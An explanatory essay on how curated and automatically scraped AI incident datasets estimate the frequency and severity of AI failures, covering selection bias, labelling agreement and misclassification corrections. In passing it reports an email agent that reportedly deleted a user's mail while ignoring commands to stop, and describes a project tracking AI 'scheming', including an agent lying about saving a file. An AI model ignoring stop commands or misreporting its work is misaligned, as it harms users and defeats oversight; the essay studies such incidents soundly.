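# Curated expert labels and large scraped datasets as evidence on how often AI fails and how badly

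## What is being estimated, and from which data

AI incident datasets record events in which artificial intelligence systems caused harm or nearly did. Governments, researchers and journalists use them to judge how often AI fails, in what ways and how badly. Some datasets are small because human editors read each case before admitting it. Others are large because software gathers millions of news articles or social media posts and uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to identify the ones that describe a failure. The AI Incident Database, which editors maintain by hand, holds about 1,600 cases. The automated monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, passed 19,000 entries in November 2026.

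An *incident* is one event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A *report* is one article, post or submission about an incident, and an incident may have many reports. When *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, its entry 3 grouped eighteen reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8.

### Four quantities in one question

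An answer to "How risky is AI?" can be a count, a rate, a share or a sum, and a dataset suited to estimating one of these may be useless for another.

Headlines mostly use the count of incidents recorded in a period. Booth (2026), for example, wrote in *TIME* that AI's potential for harm had become clearer, then reported that incident reports in the AI Incident Database had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Such a count rises when AI fails more often, but also when more people use AI, newspapers take more interest, or the database's editors have more time.

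A rate divides the count by exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong, such as uses of a chatbot, systems in service or miles driven. Aviation has a good measure of exposure in passenger miles, and McGregor cites a calculation that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. None of the AI datasets described below counts uses. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead reports incidents as a percentage of all AI news, and that percentage has declined. But it is divided by news coverage rather than use, so a surge of product launches would lower it without preventing any failures.

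The share of incidents in each category is a third quantity, and the one that the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) follows across 14 themes. Shares have an attractive property: a collection can miss nine failures in ten and still get them right, provided it misses them evenly. If it does not, the recorded share of category k is

p_k r_k / (p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … ),

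where p_k is the true share and r_k the chance that a failure of that category gets into the collection at all. Editors can move r_k a long way by themselves. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 into ten groups and puts 25 of them (17%) under political influence. Going by their titles, 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, the editor, had decided to work back through the local press there. Without them the political share falls to 8%. Atherton warns readers not to take the groups as frequencies, and the arithmetic bears the warning out.

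The last quantity is the scale of harm, the sum of how bad each incident was. Atherton's list includes a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, and a platform used by scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds. Each has one incident number in the database, as does Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system wants to know the expected harm per use, which is the number of incidents per use multiplied by the average harm per incident. A count of incidents alone gives neither of these.

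### One failure, from event to statistic

On 23 February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act in a person's accounts, reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta and ignored commands to stop. Atherton lists the case as Incident 1542. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects posts on X about AI systems that seemed to act covertly or against their users' wishes, and one of its examples is almost certainly the same event. We can therefore follow the case through both a curated and a scraped dataset.

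A failure enters a dataset only after it happens and someone notices it. No dataset records how many other agents had access to someone's email that day and behaved well, so any failure rate lacks a denominator. This failure was easy to notice, since the user was typing "STOP". Subtler failures are easier to miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model misstating its own reasoning, and suggest that people may rarely notice one outside an experiment. A dataset can therefore contain no records of a failure, however often it happens.

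Next, somebody must report the failure. An AI researcher whose agent gets out of control has an audience, whereas a shop owner with the same problem may tell only a relative. When the chance of a failure being recorded depends on the thing being measured, the result is *selection bias*. It can enter when people notice failures, when they report them and when someone collects the reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and carried an image or a link to a shared conversation, so their search would miss a plain-text complaint. The AI Incident Database added the email case in its May to July batch, at least two months after the event. A chart by date of entry would therefore place this winter failure in spring or summer.

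A person or a program then *labels* the case. Atherton filed it under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues filed it under misalignment. The accounts also differ on the damage. In the database's title the agent "tried to delete" emails, while in the scraped version it bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of them. The severity score ought to be higher for the scraped version.

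A made-up batch of 1,000 articles can illustrate the standard measures of labelling error. Suppose 100 of the articles describe a real incident. The *prevalence*, the true share of cases that belong to the category, is 10%. A classifier flags 90 articles, 72 of them correctly. Its *recall*, the share of true cases that it finds, is 72%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of non-cases that it correctly rejects, is 882 out of 900, or 98%. The final count of 90 is close to the true 100 only because the 18 false alarms offset most of the 28 misses, which might not happen in a different batch. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.76 for the comparable step in *RiskNet*, a dataset built largely from news archives.

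Duplicate reports can also distort the count, which will be too high if the software fails to merge two reports of one event and too low if it merges reports of two separate events. The OECD monitor's entries for 12 November 2026 include two on the use of smart glasses to cheat in South Korea's tax accountant exam, one of which also covers the law school exam.

The number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. For example, one chatbot study found that Perplexity sent shoppers to fake or risky shops at a rate of 15%, ChatGPT at 8% and Gemini at 4%. Such measured rates are rare, but the OECD monitor logged the whole study as one incident.

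### The main datasets

The **AI Incident Database** takes submissions from the public, which editors review. It describes its scope as "harms or near harms realized in the real world". It adds incidents slowly, but the rate is rising. In earlier instalments of the roundup, Atherton (2025) reports 101 new incidents for August to October 2025 (numbers 1153 to 1253), and Atherton (2026) reports 108 for November to January. The numbering implies 109 for February to April. The 148 that followed (numbers 1471 to 1618) work out at 1.6 a day.

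The **OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor** draws on Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The same check then runs on the individual articles, and the event's label can change if most of them are classified differently. Another model writes the title, summary, harm type and other details, and compares the event with existing entries to catch duplicates.

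Under the OECD's definitions, an *incident* requires actual harm, while a *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The headline total includes both, so anyone who quotes it as a number of failures is also counting hazards. These include a drone software start-up's $30 million funding round and, in the OECD monitor's entries for 10 November, a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

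The OECD monitor had about 16,299 entries when the newest was dated 9 July 2026, about 17,048 in the OECD's mid-September listing, and about 19,011 on 12 November. It grew by 11 entries a day over the summer and 34 a day in the autumn. The OECD's account of its method gives two figures for the daily yield, "around 10" and "on average 30". The OECD has also been re-annotating older entries, which could account for some of the growth, so the increase may not mean that AI failed three times as often in the autumn.

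**RiskNet**, from a group at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, starts from 683 million raw records, most of them English-language news from 2022 to 2025. Keyword filters cut these to about 2.4 million items about AI, and a licensed collection of negative Chinese news about AI, which skipped the keyword step, added 2.98 million. A language model then kept the 777,100 items that described a risk, and from those the 264,776 that described a specific event, with an actor, a type of incident, an AI system and a time or place. Merging these produced 54,386 clusters, each meant to be one incident. The existing release is a snapshot, so it has no daily pace to compare. It is also not independent of the curated collections, because the AI Incident Database is one of its sources, and Zhang and colleagues trained their merging model on that database and on AIAAIC, another manual collection.

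The **Loss of Control Observatory**, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, is the source of the email case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A quick screening by a model left 183,420 posts, which they call "incident reports" whether or not they are credible. A stronger model scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users intend. They merged the 895 posts that scored 5 or more into 698 distinct incidents, or between four and five a day. An incident need not have caused harm to count, so a coding agent that lied about saving a file and was caught in time would qualify.

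### Selection and labelling are separate choices

"Curated" and "scraped" each refer to both a way of selecting cases and a way of labelling them, but a dataset can combine human selection with machine labelling. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, for instance, takes 1,600 incidents that people submitted to the AI Incident Database and its editors approved, and uses a language model to assign the risk category, cause and severity.

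| | People assign the labels | Software assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|
| **People select the cases** | AI Incident Database, with the themes into which Atherton sorts new entries | AI Incident Tracker of the MIT AI Risk Initiative |
| **Software selects the cases** | The test set of Zhang and colleagues: 2,000 articles drawn at random from AI news and sorted by annotators | OECD monitor; the full RiskNet; the Observatory of Shaffer Shane and colleagues |

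Better labels don't correct a badly selected set of cases. Improving the MIT tracker's model will not remove the Kosovo cluster from its input, and the MIT Initiative says that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. RiskNet's test set is small, but unlike the curated collections, it was drawn at random. Its annotators found that 193 of the 2,000 articles, or 9.65%, described a concrete incident. This is a sound estimate of how common such articles are in the AI news they were drawn from, but not of how often AI fails.

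### Bias and variance

*Bias* is the amount by which an estimate would miss on average if one repeated the whole exercise many times. *Variance* measures how much the estimate would jump about from one repetition to the next. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose that 20% of all AI failures involve fraud. A team of experts draws 100 failures at random and labels every one correctly. Their estimate of the fraud share is unbiased, with a typical error of 4 percentage points (the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100). A scraper collects 10,000 failures from the news, where a fraud is twice as likely to be reported as any other failure. The fraud share in the scraped data will be about 0.4 / 1.2, or 33%. The random error is now only half a point, but the estimate is about 13 points too high, and collecting 100,000 cases would not reduce that bias.

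This is the standard argument for small, careful datasets, and it is correct if the cases are drawn at random. But nobody has a list of all AI failures to draw from, and editors find cases through submissions, news and their own curiosity. Expert labelling removes the bias from wrong labels, but not the bias from how editors choose cases. If their choices shifted the expected fraud share by 15 points, the typical error of a 100-case collection would be about 16 points, which is larger than the scraped dataset's error.

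### What each side claims for its method

McGregor argues for a curated collection because companies repeat one another's mistakes when nobody has recorded them in a form that engineers and product managers can search. The database is meant to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system?" Grouping several reports under one incident number also preserves disagreement about what happened, as with the Boeing crashes, where people dispute how far the technology or the crew was at fault. Atherton adds that deliberately searching local reporting preserves incidents that the international press never covered. These are good reasons to catalogue the kinds of failure that exist, for which one well-documented case of each is enough, but they give little support for estimates of frequency. McGregor hoped that researchers would one day track incidents "at the population level",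 but the paper does not explain how voluntary submissions would allow this.

People who build automated collections justify them by volume and speed. The OECD wanted real-time evidence for regulators and described the incidents reported in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg". Zhang and colleagues consider manual collections too small for continuous monitoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) similarly argues that labelling by careful human review becomes impractical as reports accumulate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues object that databases fed by the news favour novel and emotive stories, and can take weeks or months to add a case when an emergency response needs it within hours.

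Speed and reach into places where journalists do not look are real advantages, but neither provides the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues tell users to treat RiskNet's counts as observations of the media, not as exhaustive measures of harm, and the OECD concedes that it probably sees only a subset of events. Shaffer Shane and colleagues criticise laboratory experiments for failing to establish how common scheming is in the real world, but they divide their own counts by the number of other posts on X because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agents were running.

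## How reliable expert labels are, and whether language models match them

News reports of AI failures often leave out why the failure happened, whether anyone intended it and how the system worked. An expert can sometimes infer these things from context. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) contrast two crashes that a keyword search would treat alike. In 2017 a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi, and in 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase count only the Uber crash as an AI harm. The train's AI played no part in the Delhi crash, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The Uber's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one late.

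Editors at the AI Incident Database apply a similar test: an event qualifies if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) admit in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the answer may be impossible to know, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI.

Experts can also decline to pick a severity level. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, rated the overall severity of 99 incidents with the first edition of its labelling scheme. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear or unknown. The share that were moderate or worse is therefore between 18% and 34%, depending on how many of the 16 belong in that group. If annotators had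 been required to pick a level every time, the labels would have given a single figure instead of this range.

### The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes schemes that classify the harm an incident caused from schemes that classify why it occurred. CSET's scheme classifies harm. Its definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the event or issue and the system's behaviour. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, and a harm issue is harm that could reasonably have occurred. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits someone, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near-miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue without imminent danger.

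Annotators using the second edition build up to a verdict in stages, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page sets out field by field:

1. They answer eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether the event was only a test. From these they judge whether one could expect harm there at all.
2. They record whether tangible harm (loss, damage or injury) occurred or could have occurred, ignoring for the moment whether AI had anything to do with it.
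3. They decide whether the system was AI, whether its behaviour led to the harm, and whether a specific, potentially identifiable person or thing suffered it.
4. They combine these answers into a level of AI tangible harm.
5. They go through a similar sequence for three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, discrimination and violations of rights.

Other fields cover deaths, injuries, how autonomous the system was, and whether its makers designed it to do harm. Many fields allow "maybe" or "unclear" as an answer. Annotators may record discrimination only when there is clear evidence of it, not because they would expect it from that kind of system.

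Two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review their work, and a random selection goes through a quality check before publication. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page still warns that "mistakes do happen". Its charts also show that the definition of harm can change which sector ranks higher. Education appears in more of the labelled incidents than public administration (15 versus 13), but in fewer of those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm (6 versus 9).

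In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these labels. CSET says it applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped.

### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, try to classify incidents by technical cause, which outsiders seldom know. Their annotators, machine learning and AI safety specialists at PhD level, infer the causes from what the incident reports reveal.

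The annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which technologies those systems used. With that list and some technical knowledge, the annotator infers the technology behind the new incident, perhaps a transformer neural network. Searching for incidents that share this technology then helps the annotator infer the cause of the failure. Each label comes with the passage that supports it, a comment explaining the reasoning, and a mark of "known" if the annotator is nearly certain or "potential" if their certainty is only above average.

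The first paper covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Each incident received an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes, for a total of about 300 labels across all 41 incidents. Of these labels, 48.68% were marked as known and 51.32% as potential. The known share is probably lower for technologies and failure causes, the labels people want most, because goals are nearly always known. If every goal label was marked as known, only about 39% of the technology and cause labels were.

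These marks let a user count the known causes alone, then add the potential ones and see how much the result changes. But looking up earlier incidents can spread mistakes. If the first few translation failures are labelled with the wrong cause, the next annotator starts from that error, so ten matching labels may be much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements. The scheme also covers only technical failures. Paeth and colleagues, who counted 188 incidents labelled with it by 2024, note that it doesn't suit deepfakes and other misuse, where the system may have worked as designed.

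### What small numbers cost

Suppose that 10% of CSET's 214 incidents fall into some category. Even if the 214 were a random sample of all AI failures, which they are not, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ),

and with p = 0.10 and n = 214 the part after the ± sign is 4 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many incidents, or 856. At CSET's pace of nearly 300 in two years, that is almost six years of work.

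Rare categories are even harder to estimate. CSET's charts show seven incidents in finance and insurance, which is 3.3% of 214. The interval is 1.6% to 6.6%, using a version of the formula better suited to small shares, so the top of the range is about four times the bottom. For a cause found in 4 of the 41 incidents in the first Goals, Methods and Failures paper, the interval runs from 4% to 23%.

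Estimates of trends are the least certain. Suppose we split the 214 incidents into an earlier and a later half, and a category rises from 10% of incidents to 15%. The uncertainty on that 5-point rise is about 9 points either way, so even if the category's share had grown by half, we couldn't tell from these data.

### How to measure agreement

All these intervals assume that the labels are right. Nobody has an answer key for AI incidents, so researchers usually check whether two experts working separately give the same label.

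The percentage of matching labels can mislead when one answer dominates. Say two reviewers each call 10 out of 100 cases serious, but only 4 of these are the same cases. They also agree on 84 cases that neither calls serious, so they match on 88%. That sounds good, but two people who each picked 10 cases at random would match on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Kappa* is the improvement over chance as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement:

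(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

*Weighted kappa* adapts this to ordered scales, on which confusing a 1 with a 4 is worse than confusing a 1 with a 2. In the usual quadratic version, it equals

1 − D_observed / D_chance.

D_observed is the average squared difference between the two reviewers' scores for the same case. D_chance is the average squared difference when we pair every score from one reviewer with every score from the other. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

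For example, suppose reviewer A scores four incidents 1, 2, 3, 4 and reviewer B scores them 1, 3, 3, 4. The average squared difference is 0.25 and the chance value is 2.5, so weighted kappa is 0.90. If B instead scores them 4, 2, 3, 4, the reviewers still match on three of the four incidents, but weighted kappa drops to 0.10. The example also shows that a single rating can change kappa a lot in a small sample.

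### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose tracker relies on automatic labels, tested the premise that experts agree in its June 2026 update. It chose ten incidents, one from each of its seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels.

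The reviewers' weighted kappa with each other was 0.31 for severity, which they rated for ten types of harm per incident. It was 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act, rated on four tiers from minimal to unacceptable. On a widely used scale, the first figure is "fair" agreement and the second is "moderate".

The severity figure may make the reviewers' agreement look worse than it was. Few incidents cause all ten types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, and the reviewers could have matched on nearly nine in ten of them, as in the example above. But the disagreements would then be concentrated in the few cases that involve serious harm, so the figure would still be a concern for anyone studying such harm. The risk-level figure depends on only ten ratings. If two reviewers had matched on seven cases out of ten, the 95% interval for their true rate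 of agreement would run from 40% to 89%.

The Initiative then compared eight language models with the consensus: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 (which the tracker currently uses), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Several matched or beat the human figure on severity, on risk domain and on the taxonomy of causes. On the finer subdomains, the models that scored below the human figure missed it by about one incident. The models did much worse on risk level, where Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than random labelling would.

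To fix this, the Initiative had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the human consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The Initiative tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the clarifications combined, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five taxonomies.

That result came from the same ten incidents that had guided the revisions, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new incidents. Picking the best of several attempts also inflates a score. If six versions of the instructions each had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one would get eight or more out of ten right. In practice, similar prompts share some errors, so the effect is smaller. The Initiative plans a larger study that will hold back some human-reviewed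 incidents to check performance.

An earlier spot check of the same tool was more reassuring. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's, with a few much further off. He called the investigation preliminary and didn't report how many incidents he checked. His figure doesn't contradict the pilot's, since labels can match often and still have a low kappa. But without a second human evaluator, he couldn't tell how many of the 20% were the model's mistakes.

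### What it means to match a low baseline

The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that automatic classification has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and is a viable way to scale up. For severity, the human baseline is 0.31, and the comparison favours the models.

Each reviewer's score came from a comparison with one other reviewer, who also made mistakes. The models' scores came from a comparison with a consensus, in which some of those mistakes should have cancelled out. We can estimate the advantage by treating weighted kappa as a correlation and the consensus as the average of two reviewers with independent errors. A third reviewer exactly as good as the first two would then score

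0.31 / √( (1 + 0.31) / 2 ) ≈ 0.38

against the consensus. This person would appear to beat the human baseline without being any better than the humans who set it. A rater who always knew the true severity would reach only about 0.69, because the consensus itself would still contain errors. A fairer test would compare each model with each reviewer separately.

The pilot's results are another reason for caution. Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B, two of the cheaper models, were among the three that most clearly beat the severity baseline. Yet Haiku was the least consistent model, giving the same answer across repeated runs only 69% of the time, and Gemma scored below chance on risk level. It seems more likely that the severity test was easy to pass than that these two models are unusually good judges of harm.

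A model that does as well as one person in the MIT baseline would not necessarily match the labels in a carefully curated dataset. The baseline measures individuals before any discussion, whereas CSET publishes a label after two people have classified the incident and others have checked their work.

None of this shows that the models are worse than experts. If two experts can't reproduce each other's severity ratings, paying for expert ratings may add little. A model that gives the same answer each time at least applies one standard throughout, and Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent. But a consistent mistake skews the ratings of all 1,600 incidents in the same direction, while the mistakes of several people may partly cancel out.

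### Agreement depends on the question

Other studies of incident labels have found much better agreement than the MIT pilot, mostly on narrower questions.

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examines what people and companies did to repair harm after incidents in the AIAAIC collection. Three coders labelled the actions and the parties involved in 200 incidents, and GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the same incidents. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model judged which work tasks AI was performing in each incident, and two researchers agreed on the correct answers. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find incidents that fit a precise question, such as how many chatbot conversations encouraged self-harm. They compared human and model judgements,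 but describe the comparison as a sanity check without statistical power and note that labels may have leaked, which would mean the judgements were not fully independent.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports the highest agreement between labelers of all. An engineer at Meta sorted 20 incidents into six classes without seeing the author's labels, and chose the same class as the author for all 20.

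| Source | What the raters judged | Agreement between people | Model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Several models at or above 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | EU AI Act risk level | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Four of eight below 0 before revision |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Fit with a monitoring question | Kappa 0.56 and 0.68 | Kappa 0.69 and 0.81 |
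| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks exposed to AI | Above the model's figure | Kappa 0.76 |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Repair actions; parties involved | 93%; 90% | 87%; 79% |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Six classes of failure | Kappa 1.00 | Not compared |

The percentages in the table can't be compared with the kappas, and the samples differ in size and difficulty. Within rows, though, the models did worse than people in two studies where people agreed well, and better where people agreed less. The advantage of being compared with a consensus could explain some of that pattern. RiskNet's annotators (kappa 0.74) and the reviewers in the scheming study (0.70) also agreed more than the MIT pair did on severity.

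The perfect score deserves some scepticism, since twenty matches out of twenty are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 15%. The engineer had also written a work that the paper cites, as the paper discloses. Still, the two raters agreed even on awkward cases. When a model invented legal citations, the incident could fit under the invention or the legal liability that followed, and both raters chose the liability.

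### Why experts disagree

The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes its reviewers' disagreements to differences in experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgement. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and so does carelessness.

A careless rater would often label the same case differently the second time. The Initiative had its models label each incident three times but reported no repeat labelling by the two reviewers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from careless mistakes. There is some evidence that differences in experience also lead to disagreement. In a trial for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three raters labelled five incidents and disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Training and written guidelines should help reduce this kind of disagreement.

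Reports that lack detail are a harder problem. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found it difficult to determine severity from what the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC records. Mylius likewise traced some of the widest gaps between model and human labels to sparse or inconsistent reports. If no article states how many people lost money, experts will guess differently, and averaging their guesses won't recover the number. Adding raters is then a waste of money, and the right label is "unknown". Paeth and colleagues expect some details to remain missing even if reporting becomes compulsory, because companies may not have kept the relevant logs.

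People can agree on what happened in an incident but disagree about whether it counts as harm. In October 2020, an automatic camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to show the match. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagree about such cases because some see an inconvenience and others see emotional distress, and therefore harm. People generally disagree more about intangible harms, and they identify death most consistently.

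Better definitions can reduce this kind of disagreement. For *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), a working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds, using an agreement score to find definitions that needed work. CSET's published rules still contain a contradiction. For a developer's test in operational conditions, the definition requires the answer "yes" if the conditions were controlled and also "no" if they were controlled, so two annotators who followed it could reach opposite answers. Paeth and colleagues found that repeated revision reduced the variation between annotators but could not remove it, partly because they bring different cultural and personal experience to the task.

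Agreement can also be high because the labels record little detail. CSET's count of injuries treats a lost limb and a scraped elbow as one injury each. Any two people can apply that rule, but the resulting number doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a label is useful or correct.

Language models can help find the unclear cases, which experts could then concentrate on. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models independently classify 6,639 incidents, most of them about security, and treated disagreement among the models as a sign of ambiguity. But models with similar training may agree on the same wrong answer, and this method would not flag the error. The analysis also rates its measurements as weaker for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which read like journalism, as do most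 of the sources in general AI incident datasets.

How much these disagreements matter depends on what one wants to estimate. The two imaginary reviewers who agreed on only 4 serious cases both put the share of serious cases at 10%. Their lists would be a poor guide to which incidents to investigate, but either list would give the same share. If one reviewer had been stricter and called 20 cases serious, that reviewer's share would have doubled. For estimating frequencies, then, the direction of the errors matters more than kappa. In the MIT pilot, 43% of the models' errors on risk level were too high and 57% too low, which is fairly balanced. But those figures pool eight models and several versions of the instructions, and a tracker that runs on one model will tend to err in the same direction as that model.

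## How automatic labelling and duplicate reports distort counts

Whether automatic labelling makes a count too high or too low depends largely on how rare the category is. RiskNet is a good dataset for studying this because Zhang and colleagues tested every stage of their software against human judgements. The count was further off after the step that merges several reports of one incident than after the labelling.

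### RiskNet's pipeline

Nearly all of RiskNet's 683 million raw records come from CommonCrawl News, an open archive of online journalism. A keyword filter first extracts each article's main keywords and keeps the article if any of them is on a list of more than 100 AI terms and products. When Zhang and colleagues ran the filter on 9,561 reports from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, it kept 95.6% of them. It probably does worse on ordinary news, because editors had already recognised those reports as stories about AI, whereas an article about families who lost their benefits may mention "a computer system" once, near the end.

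In the second stage, a language model classifies each remaining article by whether it describes an AI risk and extracts details such as the system, the people involved and the harm. Articles with enough detail to identify a specific event become "event-level" reports. Commentary, policy analysis and other general writing about AI risk goes into a "discussion-level" class, which is excluded from the incident count.

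The test set of 2,000 articles contained 193 event-level reports. The model flagged 163 articles as event-level, 147 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.76. The published figures also imply that at least 34 of the 46 reports it missed went into the discussion class, so the model usually classified the missed reports as being about AI risk but not as describing a specific event. Zhang and colleagues accept these misses in order to have reliable material for the third stage, which merges the reports into clusters.

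In the last stage, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B labels each cluster by risk level, cause and domain. On the four risk levels of the EU AI Act, it was right 54% of the time. A larger model was right 53% of the time before fine-tuning and 51% after. The test may have favoured the models, because the experts who settled the correct answers started from labels that a language model had proposed. But the two reviewers in the MIT pilot reached only moderate agreement on risk level, so some of these errors may be cases on which reasonable people differ.

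We can't tell from an accuracy of 54% how wrong the overall shares are, because that depends on the direction of the errors. The paper gives only accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), so finding out which levels the model confuses would require working it out from the public benchmark.

The same model's accuracy on the 25 risk subdomains is much higher, at 93%, but that figure counts each subdomain as a separate yes-or-no decision, and most subdomains obviously don't apply to a given incident. With an error rate of 6.6% per decision, the model averages about 1.6 wrong decisions per incident.

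### From the true share to the observed share

Let p be the true share of articles that belong to a category, and q the share that a classifier flags. The flags come from two groups. Among the true cases, the classifier flags a fraction equal to its recall. Among all the other articles, it wrongly flags a fraction equal to 1 minus its specificity. Together they make

q = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

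Anyone who knows both error rates can run this backwards. Collecting the terms in p turns the right-hand side into (1 − specificity) + p × (recall + specificity − 1), which gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it fails when recall equals 1 minus specificity. The classifier then flags true cases and non-cases at the same rate, so the number of flags contains no information about p.

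RiskNet's model correctly rejected 1,791 of the 1,807 test articles that were not event-level reports, a specificity of about 99.1%. With a true share of 9.65%, the formula gives

q = 0.762 × 9.65% + 0.0089 × 90.35% ≈ 8.2%.

The resulting count is about 16% too low. Applying the correction to the unrounded q necessarily gives 9.65%, because the error rates came from the same articles.

Now suppose the same error rates apply to a much rarer category that makes up 0.1% of articles. A million articles contain 1,000 true cases, and the classifier finds 762 of them. It also wrongly flags about 0.9% of the other 999,000, or roughly 8,850 articles. In total, it flags about 9,600 articles, or 1% of the million. This is almost ten times the true number, and 92% of the flags are false.

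| True share of articles | Share flagged | False flags among all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.9% | 4% |
| 9.65% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 3.6% | 3.6% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 0.96% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 0.89% | 99% |

The two kinds of error cancel out at 3.6%. The classifier undercounts categories more common than that and overcounts rarer ones. The bottom two rows are almost the same, although one category is ten times as common as the other.

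Automatic labelling also distorts trends. If a category doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of articles, the flagged share rises by only 8%, from 0.96% to 1.04%. Someone watching for a new kind of failure could easily dismiss that as noise. Scraping more articles would reduce the noise, but the doubling would still look like an 8% rise.

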